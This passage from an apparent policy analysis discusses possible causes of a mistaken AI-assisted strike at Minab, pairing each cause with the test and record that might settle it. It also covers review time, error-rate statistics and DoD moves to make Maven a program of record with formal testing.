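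These accounts could all be true. If an old file listed the building as a military site, the software could have displayed the file correctly, and a person could have approved the strike after seeing it. Palantir could then fairly say that its code had worked. But testers would not stop at the code, since the system they test includes its data, its displays and the people who use it. Each possible cause points to a different kind of test and a different record:

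| Possible cause | Test that might have revealed the weakness | Record that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | An exercise with old files for buildings that have changed use | The age and source of the information on the target |
| A model's mistake | A test on unfamiliar images of schools and similar buildings | The model's version and what it reported |
| Too much reliance on AI | A test of whether staff notice errors that testers have planted | What the staff saw and how long they had |
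| An ignored warning | An exercise in which someone raises a doubt about a target | Who received the warning, and when |

None of these records is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether DoD skipped a test, ran one and ignored the result, or ran one that could not have caught the problem.

A human decision-maker may also miss the error, because an officer who reviews a target using the same outdated file as the software has no independent way to notice it. The time available for review matters too, and a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared them equally, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. But planners may have studied many of the targets for months before the war, so the pace of the strikes does not show how carefully anyone checked this one.

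A single strike cannot establish an error rate. Suppose that one of 1,000 targets was a mistake. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. A targeting process could pass a demanding test showing that it was wrong less than 1% of the time, and still be expected to make several mistakes across 1,000 targets. In practice, outsiders do not know how many of the other strikes hit the wrong place, so even the number of mistakes is uncertain.

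On 9 March, nine days into the war, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", with its own stable funding, by the end of September. According to the memorandum, quoted in DefenseScoop (2026), this would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation". Such memoranda routinely list the benefits of a new status, so the phrase should not be read as an admission that earlier testing was poor. The order also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, apparently to the CDAO, according to the trade publication GovConWire.

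The White House's October 2024 framework, which set testing rules for casualty estimates and other high-impact uses of AI, was still in force when the war began. DoD's findings could show whether staff used AI in either way at Minab and, if so, whether there was a test report or waiver.
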